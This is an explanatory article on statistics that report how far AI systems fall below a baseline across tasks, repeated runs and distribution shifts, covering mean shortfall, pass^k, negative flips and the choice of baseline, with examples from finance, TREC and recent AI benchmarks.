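# Reporting how far AI systems fall below a baseline across tasks and distribution shifts

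## Scores, baselines and shortfalls

Downside measures are statistics that describe how far results fall below a chosen standard, without counting how far other results rise above it. Economists developed most of them for investments, starting in the 1950s. They are useful for AI systems because testing one usually produces more scores than anyone will read. Testers run the system on many tasks, repeat them, and change the conditions to see whether it still works. They then summarize the scores, usually as an average. An average is a poor summary for a reader who needs the system to reach a certain level on every task and under every condition, because a high score on one task offsets a low score on another.

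### The score table

The raw data form a table in which each cell holds one system's score on one task under one condition. A task might be solving a set of programming problems or sorting X-rays. A condition is whatever the testers change while the task stays the same, such as the hospital that supplied the X-rays or the language of the instructions.

One cell is often based on several runs. A run is a single attempt at the task, or a single training of the system when researchers train it more than once to see how much the results vary. Attempts vary because language models generate text partly at random. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps, can fail at a task it has completed before. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes a measure called outcome consistency, which is whether an agent keeps succeeding, or keeps failing, on repeated attempts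 at the same task. It has separate measures for whether the agent's steps and costs are similar each time.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) objects to the usual ways of reporting such results, which are a single run, an average of several runs, or the best of several. An agent that succeeds on only one of ten attempts at each task still gets a perfect best-of-ten score. An average is less misleading, but it gives 50% both to an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and to one that solves every task half the time.

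A baseline is the score with which testers compare the system's score in a cell. It may be a person's score on the same task, an earlier version's score or a fixed requirement, and it can vary from cell to cell. The difference is the system's score minus the baseline in the same cell. The shortfall is the distance below the baseline, and it is zero when the system is at or above it. With a baseline of 68, a score of 56 gives a difference of −12 and a shortfall of 12. Scores of 72 and 88 give differences of +4 and +20, but both give a shortfall of zero. The shortfall ignores how far a score exceeds the baseline so that a surplus on one task cannot offset a failure on another.

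The mean shortfall puts the whole table into one number:

mean shortfall = average over all cells of max(0, baseline − score)

The shortfall in each cell is max(0, baseline − score), so scores at or above the baseline count as zero. These zeros stay in the average. Without them, the average would measure only the size of a shortfall where one occurs, and a system that fails in one cell out of a thousand could look as bad as one that fails in every cell. The shortfall frequency, reported alongside the average, is the share of cells in which the system scores below the baseline.

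### Distribution shift

Most machine learning assumes that the data a system encounters in use resembles the data it learned from. A distribution shift occurs when that assumption fails. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, writes this as p_train ≠ p_test, meaning that the probabilities of encountering various kinds of data differ between training and testing, for instance because the place or time has changed. Outsiders rarely know what data a commercial system learned from, so a looser definition is more practical. It includes any change between the conditions a system was built or first tested on (the familiar conditions) and the conditions in which people now use it (the shifted conditions).

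A hospital that buys a new scanner creates a shift of this kind. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) had PathGen-CLIP, a model trained on 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and texts, classify small patches of tissue images from five hospitals as tumour or normal. Three of the hospitals used the same type of scanner, and the other two each used a different one. Guan and Zhou treated the first three as the familiar conditions, although the model had not trained on images from any of the five, because they wanted to imitate a buyer who cannot see the training data. They scored the model by AUC, the chance that it gives a random tumour patch a higher tumour rating than a random normal patch. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

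At one of the two new hospitals, the AUC fell by about 0.25 in all twenty batches of 5,000 images. At the other, it rose by 0.03 to 0.05, so the shortfall there is zero if the baseline is the model's own score on familiar data. Averaging the two differences gives a loss of roughly 0.1, which doesn't describe either hospital. Although the twenty batches are good evidence about the hospital they came from, they are weak evidence of how the model would perform on any third scanner.

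The size of the shift did not predict how the AUC changed. Both new sets of images differed a great deal from the familiar ones by every measure that Guan and Zhou tried. On one measure, the Mahalanobis distance, the images from the hospital where the AUC rose were about 270 times as far from the familiar set as ordinary variation would put them, compared with about 130 times for the hospital where it fell sharply. Testers therefore cannot infer the shortfall from the change in the inputs and have to measure it against correct answers.

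### Four invented systems

In this example, testers try four invented systems on five tasks, both in familiar conditions and under a shift. Each entry shows how many points a system scored above or below the baseline.

| System | Familiar, tasks 1 to 5 | Shifted, tasks 1 to 5 | Familiar average | Shifted average | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
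| B | 0, 0, 0, 20, 20 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8, −12, −12 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 16, 16, 16, −4, −4 | 16, −4, −4, −4, −4 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

A, B, C and D all average +4. Averaging each condition separately distinguishes A, but B, C and D still each average 8 in the familiar condition and 0 in the shifted one, so these averages give no grounds for choosing among them. However, B never falls below the baseline, while C falls 12 points below it in two of the ten cells and D falls 4 points below it in six.

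The mean shortfall is zero for A and B, (12 + 12) / 10 = 2.4 for C, and (6 × 4) / 10 = 2.4 for D. It therefore distinguishes B from C and D, which the averages could not do, but it does not distinguish C from D. C and D tie because the mean shortfall equals the shortfall frequency times the average depth of the failures, which gives 0.2 × 12 for C and 0.6 × 4 for D. The overall average equals the mean surplus minus the mean shortfall, which gives 6.4 − 2.4 for C and D and 4 − 0 for A and B.

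The shortfalls depend on the choice of baseline. Under the shift, B and C each lose 20 points on tasks 4 and 5, and D loses 20 points on tasks 2 and 3. If the testers had used each system's own familiar result as the baseline, as Guan and Zhou did, B, C and D would each show two shortfalls of 20 points under the shift, and B would look no safer than the others. B shows no shortfall on tasks 4 and 5 in the table only because it started far enough above the baseline used there.

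### Where downside measurement came from

Investors have the same problem with returns that testers have with scores. The economist A. D. Roy proposed a rule for it in "Safety First and the Holding of Assets" (*Econometrica*, July 1952). *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) describes the rule, which is that an investor should choose the portfolio with the smallest probability of disaster, where disaster means ending below a level of wealth fixed in advance. For a score table, this means minimising the shortfall frequency. The rule would rank A and B joint first, then C, then D. It does not account for the depth of shortfalls, so C would stay ahead of D even if its two failures were of 50 points instead of 12.

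Harry Markowitz published his own theory of portfolios in the same year. Sullivan (2011), in *A.D. Roy*, compares the two and identifies John Hicks as a partial forerunner. In 1935 Hicks suggested describing an investment by a mean and some measure of dispersion, but he did not settle on a measure. Markowitz chose variance, the average squared distance from the mean, which counts a return above the mean as heavily as one equally far below it. For example, Estrada, in *Volatility* (2026), reports that shares in the software company Oracle had a volatility (the square root of the variance) of 91.7% a year between 1995 and 2004, mostly because of a gain of 289.8% in 1999.

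In his 1959 book, Markowitz considered the semideviation, the square root of the average squared distance below a reference point, but he kept the standard deviation for reasons of "cost, convenience, and familiarity", as Estrada quotes him. In his Nobel lecture he said that semivariance, the square of the semideviation, seemed "more plausible than variance as a measure of risk", since it counts only adverse deviations. The longer quotation in *Mean-Semivariance Behavior* (Estrada, 2003) is more tentative, with a "perhaps" before the whole idea.

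*Comparing downside risk measures for heavy tailed distributions* traces this work from Roy to Bawa in 1975 and Fishburn in 1977, who used what finance calls lower partial moments. A textbook chapter, *Alternative Risk Measures*, defines these as the average of max(0, target − return) raised to some power. At power 1, with the baseline as the target and the score as the return, this is the mean shortfall. Finance later added the worst-fraction average (CVaR), which is the average result in a stated worst share of cases.

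Investors kept using variance anyway, and arguably lost little by it. Estrada ranked the stock indices of 47 countries and 65 industries by volatility and by seven downside measures, and the volatility ranking had an average correlation of 0.86 with the other seven. Cesarone, Corradini and Giunta (2026), in *Semivariance and Semivolatility in Portfolio Selection*, compared seventeen investment strategies on American shares and found that replacing volatility with its below-mean counterpart made no significant difference to return per unit of volatility. When results are distributed symmetrically around their mean, the below-mean semideviation is the standard deviation divided by √2, so the two give the same ranking.

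That argument is weaker for AI scores. Each of Estrada's indices pools many companies, but test scores need not be spread evenly. B and C are mirror images around their shared average of +4, so any measure that treats both directions alike gives them the same value, though only C ever fails. Even within Estrada's data, the probability of loss, which corresponds to the shortfall frequency, had the lowest correlation with volatility in the pooled ranking, at 0.66. Among emerging markets alone the correlation was 0.29, which was not statistically significant. Cesarone and colleagues also found that measuring losses against a market index instead of the portfolio's own mean mostly changed their results more than excluding the upside did, although many of those estimates were imprecise.

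### Low scores and harm

Unlike an investor's shortfall, which is already measured in money, a shortfall in test scores is measured in points. To judge how much it matters, someone has to specify how much harm results from scoring a given number of points below the baseline.

The word "risk" is ambiguous here. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that in finance it may mean uncertainty about returns, while safety engineers use it to mean the probability of an event together with its consequences. ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many product safety standards are based, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A mean shortfall of 2.4 does not measure risk under the engineers' definition.

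*CENTRY* (2026), a framework for estimating AI risk over time, starts from a similar definition by the US standards institute NIST. It defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period, so an outcome adds more to the risk if it is more likely or more harmful. The magnitude depends on the type and severity of the harm, how many people and systems it could affect, and how quickly the effects could spread. A score table includes none of this information, and *CENTRY* does not directly observe the losses or their probabilities either.

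Some invented costs show how much the missing information matters. Suppose task 5 is checking drug doses, where each point below the baseline costs $1,000, and the other four tasks are clerical, at $10 a point. Over the ten cells, C's shortfalls cost $12,120 and D's cost $8,160. If task 2 were the dose-checking task instead, and task 5 were clerical, C's shortfalls would cost $240 and D's would cost $4,200. The scores are the same in both cases, as is the mean shortfall of 2.4 that C and D share.

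A tumour classifier whose AUC drops by 0.25 ranks patches much worse than before. But the number of patients this harms depends on the score at which the hospital raises an alarm and on whether a pathologist looks at every slide anyway.

Scoring at or above the baseline on every task doesn't prove that a system is safe either. If the human baseline for dose checking is 70 out of 100, system A's score of 74 is above it, but the system still gets 26 doses wrong.

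## Choosing the baseline and a common scale

The human score of 70 in the dose-checking example is one of several baselines a hospital could use. Depending on what it wants to know, it could also compare the system with last year's version, a competing product, or a score that a regulator requires.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Has the system learned anything about the task? | Too low for most decisions |
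| Human performance | Would a person have done better? | Depends on which people the testers measured |
| Previous version | Did the update break something that worked? | The old version may have been poor |
| Rival or median system | Would another available system have done better? | Moves whenever the field changes |
| Fixed requirement | Is the system good enough for this use? | Someone has to justify the number |
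| The system's own familiar score | How much does the system lose when conditions change? | Counts against systems that started high |

Human baselines need particular care because the comparison depends on who was tested. If the baseline score of 70 came from trainees, and experienced pharmacists score 95 on the same questions, then using the pharmacists as the baseline moves system A from 4 points above it to 21 points below it. A fixed requirement avoids this problem, but choosing one takes information about harm that a score table doesn't contain.

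### Raising the baseline

Suppose the testers raise every baseline in the example of the four invented systems by 5 points. The mean shortfalls of A, B, C and D rise from 0, 0, 2.4 and 2.4 to 1.0, 4.0, 3.4 and 5.4. B, which had no shortfalls before, now has a larger mean shortfall than C, because eight of B's ten scores were exactly at the old baseline and are now 5 points short, while C's eight good scores were 8 points above it. The shortfall frequency changes even more. A now falls short in all ten cells, though by only one point each, and C still falls short in only two.

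The ranking of B and C by mean shortfall reverses when the baseline is raised by 4 points. Testers who don't know the right baseline to within 4 points therefore can't tell which of the two has the smaller mean shortfall, and they should report both means at several baselines.

The differences disappear at much higher baselines. If the baseline rises by 20 points, no system beats it in any cell, so each system's mean shortfall is 16, the baseline minus its average score. Whenever no system beats the baseline in any cell, the mean shortfall gives the same information as the average score.

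### Two baselines for one search engine

In the 2014 web track of TREC, a series of evaluations of search systems run by NIST, for example, the organisers supplied two baselines, made with the search engines Indri and Terrier. One measure was ERR@20, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when useful pages appear near the top of the first twenty results. NIST's *Web Track, Risk-sensitive Task results* gives the scores of uogTrDwsts, a submission from the University of Glasgow. The submission averaged 0.1747 over 50 queries, which is 0.0140 below Terrier and 0.0218 above Indri. Glasgow had named Terrier, its own search engine, as the baseline for this submission, so it did worse than its baseline, but a report that used only Indri would have shown an improvement. On NDCG@20, another measure of the same result lists, the submission scored above both baselines.

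Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of an average difference, as it did here, but it can't change the order of the submissions, because it shifts all their average differences by the same amount. The order can change when losses count for more than gains. *TREC 2014 Web Track Overview* (Collins-Thompson, Macdonald and colleagues, 2015) ranked twelve submissions by URisk, an average difference from the baseline that weighted losses six times as heavily as gains. ICTNET14RSR1 came first against the Indri baseline and ninth against the Terrier baseline. The two baselines had fairly similar averages on ERR@20 (0.153 and 0.189) but differed by more than 0.10 on 17 of the 50 queries. Collins-Thompson and colleagues suggest that some teams may have tuned their systems to one baseline and not the other.

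Teams could also nominate their own baselines. ICTNET14RSR3 had a URisk of −0.16 against Indri and −0.21 against Terrier, but between −0.01 and −0.03 against three other submissions from the same team. A reader who saw only the team's own comparisons would think it had lost almost nothing. However, a team's own baselines don't always make its results look better. ICTNET14RSR1 did worse against the same three submissions than against either official baseline.

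### Baselines that favour similar systems

Measuring shortfall against a baseline favours systems that are strong and weak on the same tasks as the baseline. Suppose the baseline scores 80 on task 1 and 40 on task 2. System A scores 85 and 45, and System B scores 45 and 85. Both average 65, but System A has no shortfall, while System B is 35 points short on task 1. If the baseline scored 40 on task 1 and 80 on task 2 instead, System B would have no shortfall and System A would be 35 points short on task 2.

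Dinçer, Ounis and Macdonald, in *Tackling Biased Baselines in the Risk-Sensitive Evaluation of Retrieval Systems*, looked for this effect in eight leading submissions to TREC's 2012 web track. They first used an Indri baseline, with losses weighted eleven times as heavily as gains. The submission with the highest average, uogTrA44xi, dropped to fourth, and srchvrs12c09 rose from second to first. A principal components analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a table, showed that srchvrs12c09, unlike uogTrA44xi, tended to do well and badly on the same queries as Indri. They then used irra12c as the baseline, a weaker submission that runs on Terrier, as uogTrA44xi does. With this baseline, uogTrA44xi came first and srchvrs12c09 fourth.

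Dinçer and colleagues used each of the eight submissions as the baseline in turn and concluded from a Friedman test (p = 0.0003) that the ranking changes significantly. That test detects consistent differences in score level, which a stronger baseline produces by lowering every system's score, so the ranks themselves are better evidence. The ranks did change, but with seven of the eight baselines, the submissions with the four highest averages all stayed ahead of the rest. The choice of baseline mostly affected the order of systems with similar averages, and a downside measure would be most useful for comparing those systems.

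As a remedy, they tried using the mean, median or best score of all the systems on each query as the baseline. These baselines gave almost exactly the same ranking as the plain averages. The only difference was that the bottom two systems changed places in one case. They concluded that no common, unbiased baseline can measure risk separately from average performance.

This conclusion is too strong. With the best score as the baseline, the result follows from arithmetic, because no system is ever above the baseline. With the mean or median, it was only observed in nine systems, whose averages ranged from 0.166 to 0.313. The four invented systems are a counterexample. They all average +4, but measured against the mean of the four in each cell, their mean shortfalls are 1.8 for A, 3.2 for B, 1.8 for C and 3.6 for D. Against the best of the four in each cell, all have a mean shortfall of 8.8.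 A drawback of the mean baseline is that it gives A and C the same shortfall, although C sometimes missed the original requirement and A never did. This happens because A's steady +4 is below the mean wherever the other systems do well.

### Using several baselines at once

Dinçer, Macdonald and Ounis (2016), in *Risk-sensitive evaluation and learning to rank using multiple baselines*, proposed ZRisk, a measure that replaces the single baseline with an expected score for each system on each task. As in a chi-squared test, the expected score is the system's total multiplied by the task's total, divided by the total across all systems and tasks. A system that earns 10% of all points is therefore expected to earn 10% of the points on each task. ZRisk divides each difference from the expected score by a standard deviation, gives negative differences extra weight, and sums the results.

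Since a system's own total helps to set its expected scores, a system that is equally bad at everything does well on ZRisk. GeoRisk, a second measure from the same paper, brings the average back in:

GeoRisk = √(average score × Φ(ZRisk / number of tasks))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

In *On The Pluses and Minuses of Risk*, Benham, Moffat and Culpepper calculated ZRisk and GeoRisk for eight systems from the 2012 track, using all 48 submissions and the Indri baseline to set the expected scores. The system irra12c was the second least risky by ZRisk but tied for last place by GeoRisk, while srchvrs12c00 was the riskiest by ZRisk but came second by GeoRisk. GeoRisk depends mostly on the average score here, because the ZRisk values were between 5.3 and 8.5 in magnitude, and after division by 50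 queries that whole range changes Φ by less than 0.03. Reporting ZRisk and the average side by side would give readers more information than combining them.

### The median competitor

Another way to use many systems is to compare each one with the median. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) does this for TabArena, a benchmark of 27 models on 51 tabular datasets. The paper defines a model's fallibility as the number of datasets on which the median model is significantly better, judged over repeated splits into training and test data. This is a shortfall frequency that leaves out differences small enough to be noise.

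A model with low fallibility isn't necessarily excellent at anything. RealMLP, a neural network that used to lead TabArena's rankings, has the second-lowest fallibility but matches the best model on only two datasets. Tschalzev and colleagues found that their measures of peak performance agreed less closely with TabArena's usual summaries than fallibility did. They also added imaginary models to the leaderboard. One that came sixth on every dataset would rank first by average rank and by Elo, a rating based on pairwise wins. Another that came first on just over half of the datasets and last on the others would miss the top ten on four of the five main summaries.

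They take this to mean that the usual summaries penalise failures more than they reward successes. For average rank, at least, a simpler explanation is that equal numbers of first and last places among 28 models average 14.5, the middle of the field.

A median baseline measures only how models compare with each other. Barring ties, 13 of the 27 models fall below the median on each dataset, even if all of them are good enough to use. No model counts as fallible if all of them are equally useless. Adding a few weak models can lower the median and improve the record of every other model, even though those models haven't changed.

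### Answers that an update breaks

When the baseline is a system's previous version, comparing average scores can hide changes on individual questions. Suppose both versions answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, but the new version gets wrong five questions that the old one answered correctly and fixes five of its errors. Researchers call each of the five new errors a negative flip. If each question is a cell scored 0 or 1, a negative flip is a shortfall of 1, so the mean shortfall and the shortfall frequency are both 5%, even though the averages are equal.

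In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) counted negative flips in several families of language models. Their rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong, so the example above would have a rate of 5/90, or 5.6%. Some of their results follow for MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MATH (harder mathematics problems).

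| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Broken / previously correct | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro | +2.1 | 365 / 1,245 | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K | +3.1 | 31 / 1,196 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 277 / 951 | 29.1% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 | 217 / 880 | 24.7% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH | +1.8 | 248 / 449 | 55.2% |

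On 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions, the Qwen update got 365 wrong that the old model had answered correctly and corrected about 430 others, for a net gain of 2.1 points. Gemma 2 gained almost seven times as much, but its negative flip rate was only slightly lower. The change in accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many correct answers an update has lost.

A negative flip doesn't always mean that a model has lost an ability. On GPQA, a test with four options per question, the old versions got between 28% and 33% right, when guessing would give 25%. Many of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which an update can't be expected to preserve. The negative flip rates on GPQA were 29% to 47%. On MMLU-Pro, too, the negative flips were concentrated among questions on which the old version had been unsure. Sheng and Lu took one answer per question from each version, so their counts can't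 separate a lasting loss from chance variation in an answer that was nearly random. The models in the table are also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and date from 2023 to 2025, so the rates for today's leading models could be quite different.

Developers can also set a limit on negative flips in advance. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* does this for a model that learns to decline questions it can't answer.

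That paper (2026) counts a correct answer that becomes a refusal as a loss, and it sets the refusal threshold by measuring these losses on images held back from training. A limit on such losses combines two of the baselines in the table above. The previous version determines what counts as a loss, and a fixed requirement determines how many losses are acceptable.

### Putting tasks on one scale

Averaging shortfalls across tasks makes sense only if a point means roughly the same thing on each task. On video games, for instance, a good score may be 20 in one game and 20,000 in another. The usual solution is to rescale each task between two reference scores:

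rescaled score = (score − low reference) / (high reference − low reference)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard way to rescale Atari scores, which assigns 0 to an agent that plays at random and 1 to an average human. A system with a rescaled score of 0.7 is 70% of the way from random play to human play, so its shortfall from the human baseline is 0.3.

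Rescaling also affects how much each task counts, because it divides every shortfall by the gap between the two references. Suppose humans beat random play by 1,000 points in one game and by 20 in another. A system that is 10 points below the human score in both has a rescaled shortfall of 0.01 in the first game and 0.5 in the second. Rescaling can therefore reverse a ranking. If system X is 200 points short in the first game only, and system Y is 10 points short in the second game only, then X has the larger mean shortfall in raw points (100 against 5), but Y has the larger mean shortfall after rescaling (0.25 against 0.1). Rescaling is reasonable if falling short by the same fraction of the gap between random and human play matters equally in every game. However, a game in which humans barely beat random play can dominate the average.

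A small gap also enlarges surpluses. Agarwal and colleagues report that two algorithms, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, had rescaled scores above 50 on the game James Bond. A score of 50 on one game adds 0.91 to an average over 55 games, nearly as much as playing every game at human level. Surpluses don't affect the mean shortfall, but a small gap can still inflate it by enlarging a failure.

Another algorithm's score is a particularly unstable reference. Procgen is a set of 16 games that tests whether agents can cope with unfamiliar situations. Researchers often reported scores on it relative to those of PPO, an older training algorithm on which many newer ones build. If PPO scores 8 on one game and a new algorithm scores 10, the ratio is 1.25. If PPO scores 0.5 on another game and the new algorithm scores 5, the ratio is 10, and most of the average comes from the game on which PPO did badly. Agarwal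 and colleagues found that PPO-normalised scores typically had a heavy-tailed distribution, so the mean depended on a small fraction of the games. They recommend rescaling between the estimated minimum and maximum scores for each game instead, so that the scale doesn't depend on how badly any one algorithm does.

Some scales discard information about how far a model falls below the baseline. As Tschalzev and colleagues explain, one of TabArena's summaries gives the best model on each dataset a score of 1 and the median model a score of 0, then raises every negative score to 0. A model slightly worse than the median and one that fails completely both get 0, and readers can't recover the difference from the published average. Testers who want others to measure shortfalls should publish the raw scores and both reference scores for every task.

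## What is averaged before the shortfall is measured

Once every cell has a baseline and the scores share a common scale, testers still have to decide whether to average before or after measuring the shortfall. They can measure the shortfall in each cell and then average the shortfalls, which gives the mean shortfall as defined so far. Or they can average some of the scores first and compare those averages with the baseline, in which case a high score can offset a low one before any shortfall is measured.

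System C has a mean shortfall of 2.4 by cell, all of it from tasks 4 and 5 under the shift. If the testers first average each task over the two conditions, tasks 4 and 5 each come to (8 − 12)/2 = −2, and the mean shortfall over the five tasks is 4/5 = 0.8. If they first average each condition over the tasks, they get +8 for the familiar condition and 0 for the shifted one, so C has no shortfall.

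| System | Mean shortfall by cell | After averaging each task over conditions | After averaging each condition over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| D | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0 |

C and D have the same shortfall when it is measured cell by cell, but D's is twice as large as C's when the testers average over conditions first. On tasks 4 and 5, C has a surplus in one condition to offset its loss in the other, while D is below the baseline in both.

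Averaging first can shrink the mean shortfall or leave it alone, but it can't increase it. Writing d for the difference in a cell:

max(0, −average of d) ≤ average of max(0, −d)

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, a general result about functions that curve or bend upwards. The inequality holds here because the right-hand side is at least zero, since no shortfall is negative, and at least minus the average of d, since each shortfall is at least −d. The two sides are equal only when no surplus is averaged with a loss.

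Averaging can, however, either raise or lower the shortfall frequency. C falls short in 20% of cells but on 40% of tasks after averaging over conditions, while D's frequency drops from 60% to 40%. Unless the testers report what they averaged, a reader can't tell whether averaging raised or lowered the published frequency.

Averaging results before measuring the shortfall makes sense when the same party bears the losses and receives the gains. A company that pays for an agent's computing time each month may not mind a slow job if a fast one makes up for it. But a patient scanned on the new scanner doesn't benefit from the model's good results on the old one, so an average over shifted data can hide a badly served group.

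The same choice comes up when a cell holds several runs. Suppose each of system B's scores is the average of two runs, one 10 points higher and one 10 points lower. Eight of B's cells are exactly at the baseline, so each contains a run that is 10 points short. The mean shortfall over all twenty runs is 80/20 = 4, but it is still zero if the runs in each cell are averaged first. For users who get a single run, the relevant figure is 4.

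### How much each task counts

An ordinary average over cells gives every cell the same weight, whether people use the system that way every day or once a year. Testers who know how people use the system can weight each cell by its share of real use:

weighted mean shortfall = sum over all cells of (share of use × shortfall)

C's two losing cells make up 20% of the table. If they make up only 2% of real use and the rest is spread evenly over the other eight cells, C's mean shortfall drops from 2.4 to 0.02 × 12 = 0.24, while D's drops only to 2.04. If the same two cells make up 60% of use, C's mean shortfall rises to 7.2 and D's to 3.2. C and D tie in the original table because equal weights give those two cells 20% of the total. C is better when they have less than 20% of the use, and D is better when they have more.

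A clinic that uses C only for tasks 4 and 5, and only with the new scanner, still faces a 12-point shortfall on every job. The weighted average is 0.24 because it combines that clinic's 12 with everybody else's zero. A report that gives a weighted average should therefore also give a figure such as the mean shortfall for each group of users.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, similarly argues from traditional software engineering that testers should assess reliability for specified users and conditions of use. Zhao also separates testing to find faults from testing to assess reliability. Tests that represent the intended use may find fewer unknown faults, but they are better evidence of how reliable the system will be in that use. A table of deliberately difficult cases is good for finding faults, but its plain average is a poor measure of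 how often users will encounter them.

Often nobody knows the shares. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, write that operators rarely record exposure, meaning how much a system is used, so a count of failures can't be turned into a rate. They want registries to publish exposure figures, such as hours of work or the number of times agents call other software. Without such figures, testers can at least calculate the mean shortfall under a few plausible sets of weights and check whether the ranking changes.

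### At least once, or every time

Many tests of agents have only two outcomes, success and failure, and testers summarise repeated attempts with a pair of measures whose names are easy to confuse. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Testers average both over tasks. If p is the chance of success on one attempt at a given task, and attempts are independent, then:

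pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = average over tasks of p^k

pass@k became standard in code generation, where a programmer can generate several candidate programs and run tests to find one that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, introduced pass^k for work where that isn't possible. A customer who receives a wrong refund doesn't care that the agent would have got it right on another try.

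Two more invented systems show what the measures detect. System E succeeds on 80% of its attempts at every task, while System F succeeds on every attempt at 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| Measure | System E | System F |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@4 | 0.998 | 0.80 |
| pass^4 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| pass^16 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Mean shortfall by task, with a baseline of 0.75 | 0 | 0.15 |

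E's pass@4 of 0.998 does not show that one attempt in five fails, which matters when nobody can tell which attempts succeeded. F's pass^4 of 0.80 does not show that F never solves the remaining fifth of the tasks, however many attempts it gets. An agent that always solves 41% of tasks and never solves the others would have the same pass^4 as E, 0.41. Reporting pass@4 as well distinguishes the two agents, because the other agent's pass@4 would also be 0.41, while E's is 0.998. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a pass^k well below pass@k suggests that success depends heavily on chance.

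For a given average success rate, E's even pattern produces the lowest possible pass^k (again by Jensen's inequality, since p^k curves upwards). pass^k is therefore higher for agents whose failures are concentrated in a few tasks. The mean shortfall by task can rank agents in the opposite order. If users require a 75% success rate on every task, E meets the requirement everywhere, while F is 75 points short on a fifth of the tasks. F is still the better choice for an employer who can find out which tasks it fails and give them to someone else, but it is useless to a customer who needs one of those tasks done.

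Both measures are also easy to miscalculate. Suppose an agent succeeds on six of eight attempts at a task. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power gives 0.32, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average. *τ-bench* gives an unbiased estimate, which is the share of possible sets of four attempts from the eight that contain only successes. Here that is 15 out of 70, or 0.21.

Real agents do rank differently depending on the measure. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, reports results for a Gemini model and an Opus model that each attempted 25 tasks eight times. Gemini solved 19 tasks at least once and Opus solved 17, so Gemini has the higher pass@8, 76% against 68%. But Opus solved 6 tasks on all eight attempts and Gemini solved none that consistently, so pass^8 is 24% for Opus and 0% for Gemini. The pass@8 difference is only two tasks and could easily be luck, while the six-task difference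 in pass^8 is harder to attribute to luck.

"Never solved" also means only that no observed attempt succeeded, which, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, doesn't establish that the probability of success is zero. An agent that succeeds on a fifth of its attempts will fail eight in a row about 17% of the time.

Sometimes the failures do recur. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) divides its analytical tasks into go, divert and stop types, and most agents attempted each task three times. On the divert tasks, pass^3 was zero for 11 of 13 agents and at most 0.111 for the other two. On the go and stop tasks, reliability varied by agent. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on stop tasks and steadier on go tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 was steadier on stop tasks and unreliable on go tasks. An average over all three types would obscure that difference, which would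 matter to a buyer who mostly needs an agent to stop when it should.

Using pass^k to predict the results of new attempts also requires those attempts to be independent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Multiplying such agents' individual success rates therefore gives the wrong probability that all of them will succeed.

### Asking the same thing in other words

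Repeating one prompt word for word doesn't reflect real use well, because people phrase the same request differently. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) replaced repeated attempts with reworded ones. They had a language model write equivalent versions of questions from six benchmarks, checked that the meaning was unchanged, and tested more than twenty models. Their Access@k is the chance that a model succeeds on at least one of k wordings, and their Reliable@k is the chance that it succeeds on all k.

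A smaller experiment with four models and three benchmarks compared five attempts at one wording with one attempt at each of five wordings. Changing the wording raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered the chance of all five attempts succeeding by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Both effects were statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. So a pass^k measured by repeating a single prompt overstates how dependable a model will be for people who word their requests differently. *τ-bench* partly avoids this problem because a language model plays the customer, and its wording varies between conversations.

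Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the models in opposite orders 53% of the time. Faghih and colleagues note that for k = 2 the two measures add up to twice the average success rate, so if two models have equal averages, a model that leads on one measure must trail on the other. Frequent reversals among near-ties are therefore to be expected, and their size is more informative. Only 11 of the 118 pairs had reversals with gaps of more than 2 points on both measures. The largest reversal was between two small Meta models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points ahead of Llama 3.1 8B on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind it on Access@5, though their averages were within 0.1 points of each other.

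### Humanity's First Exam

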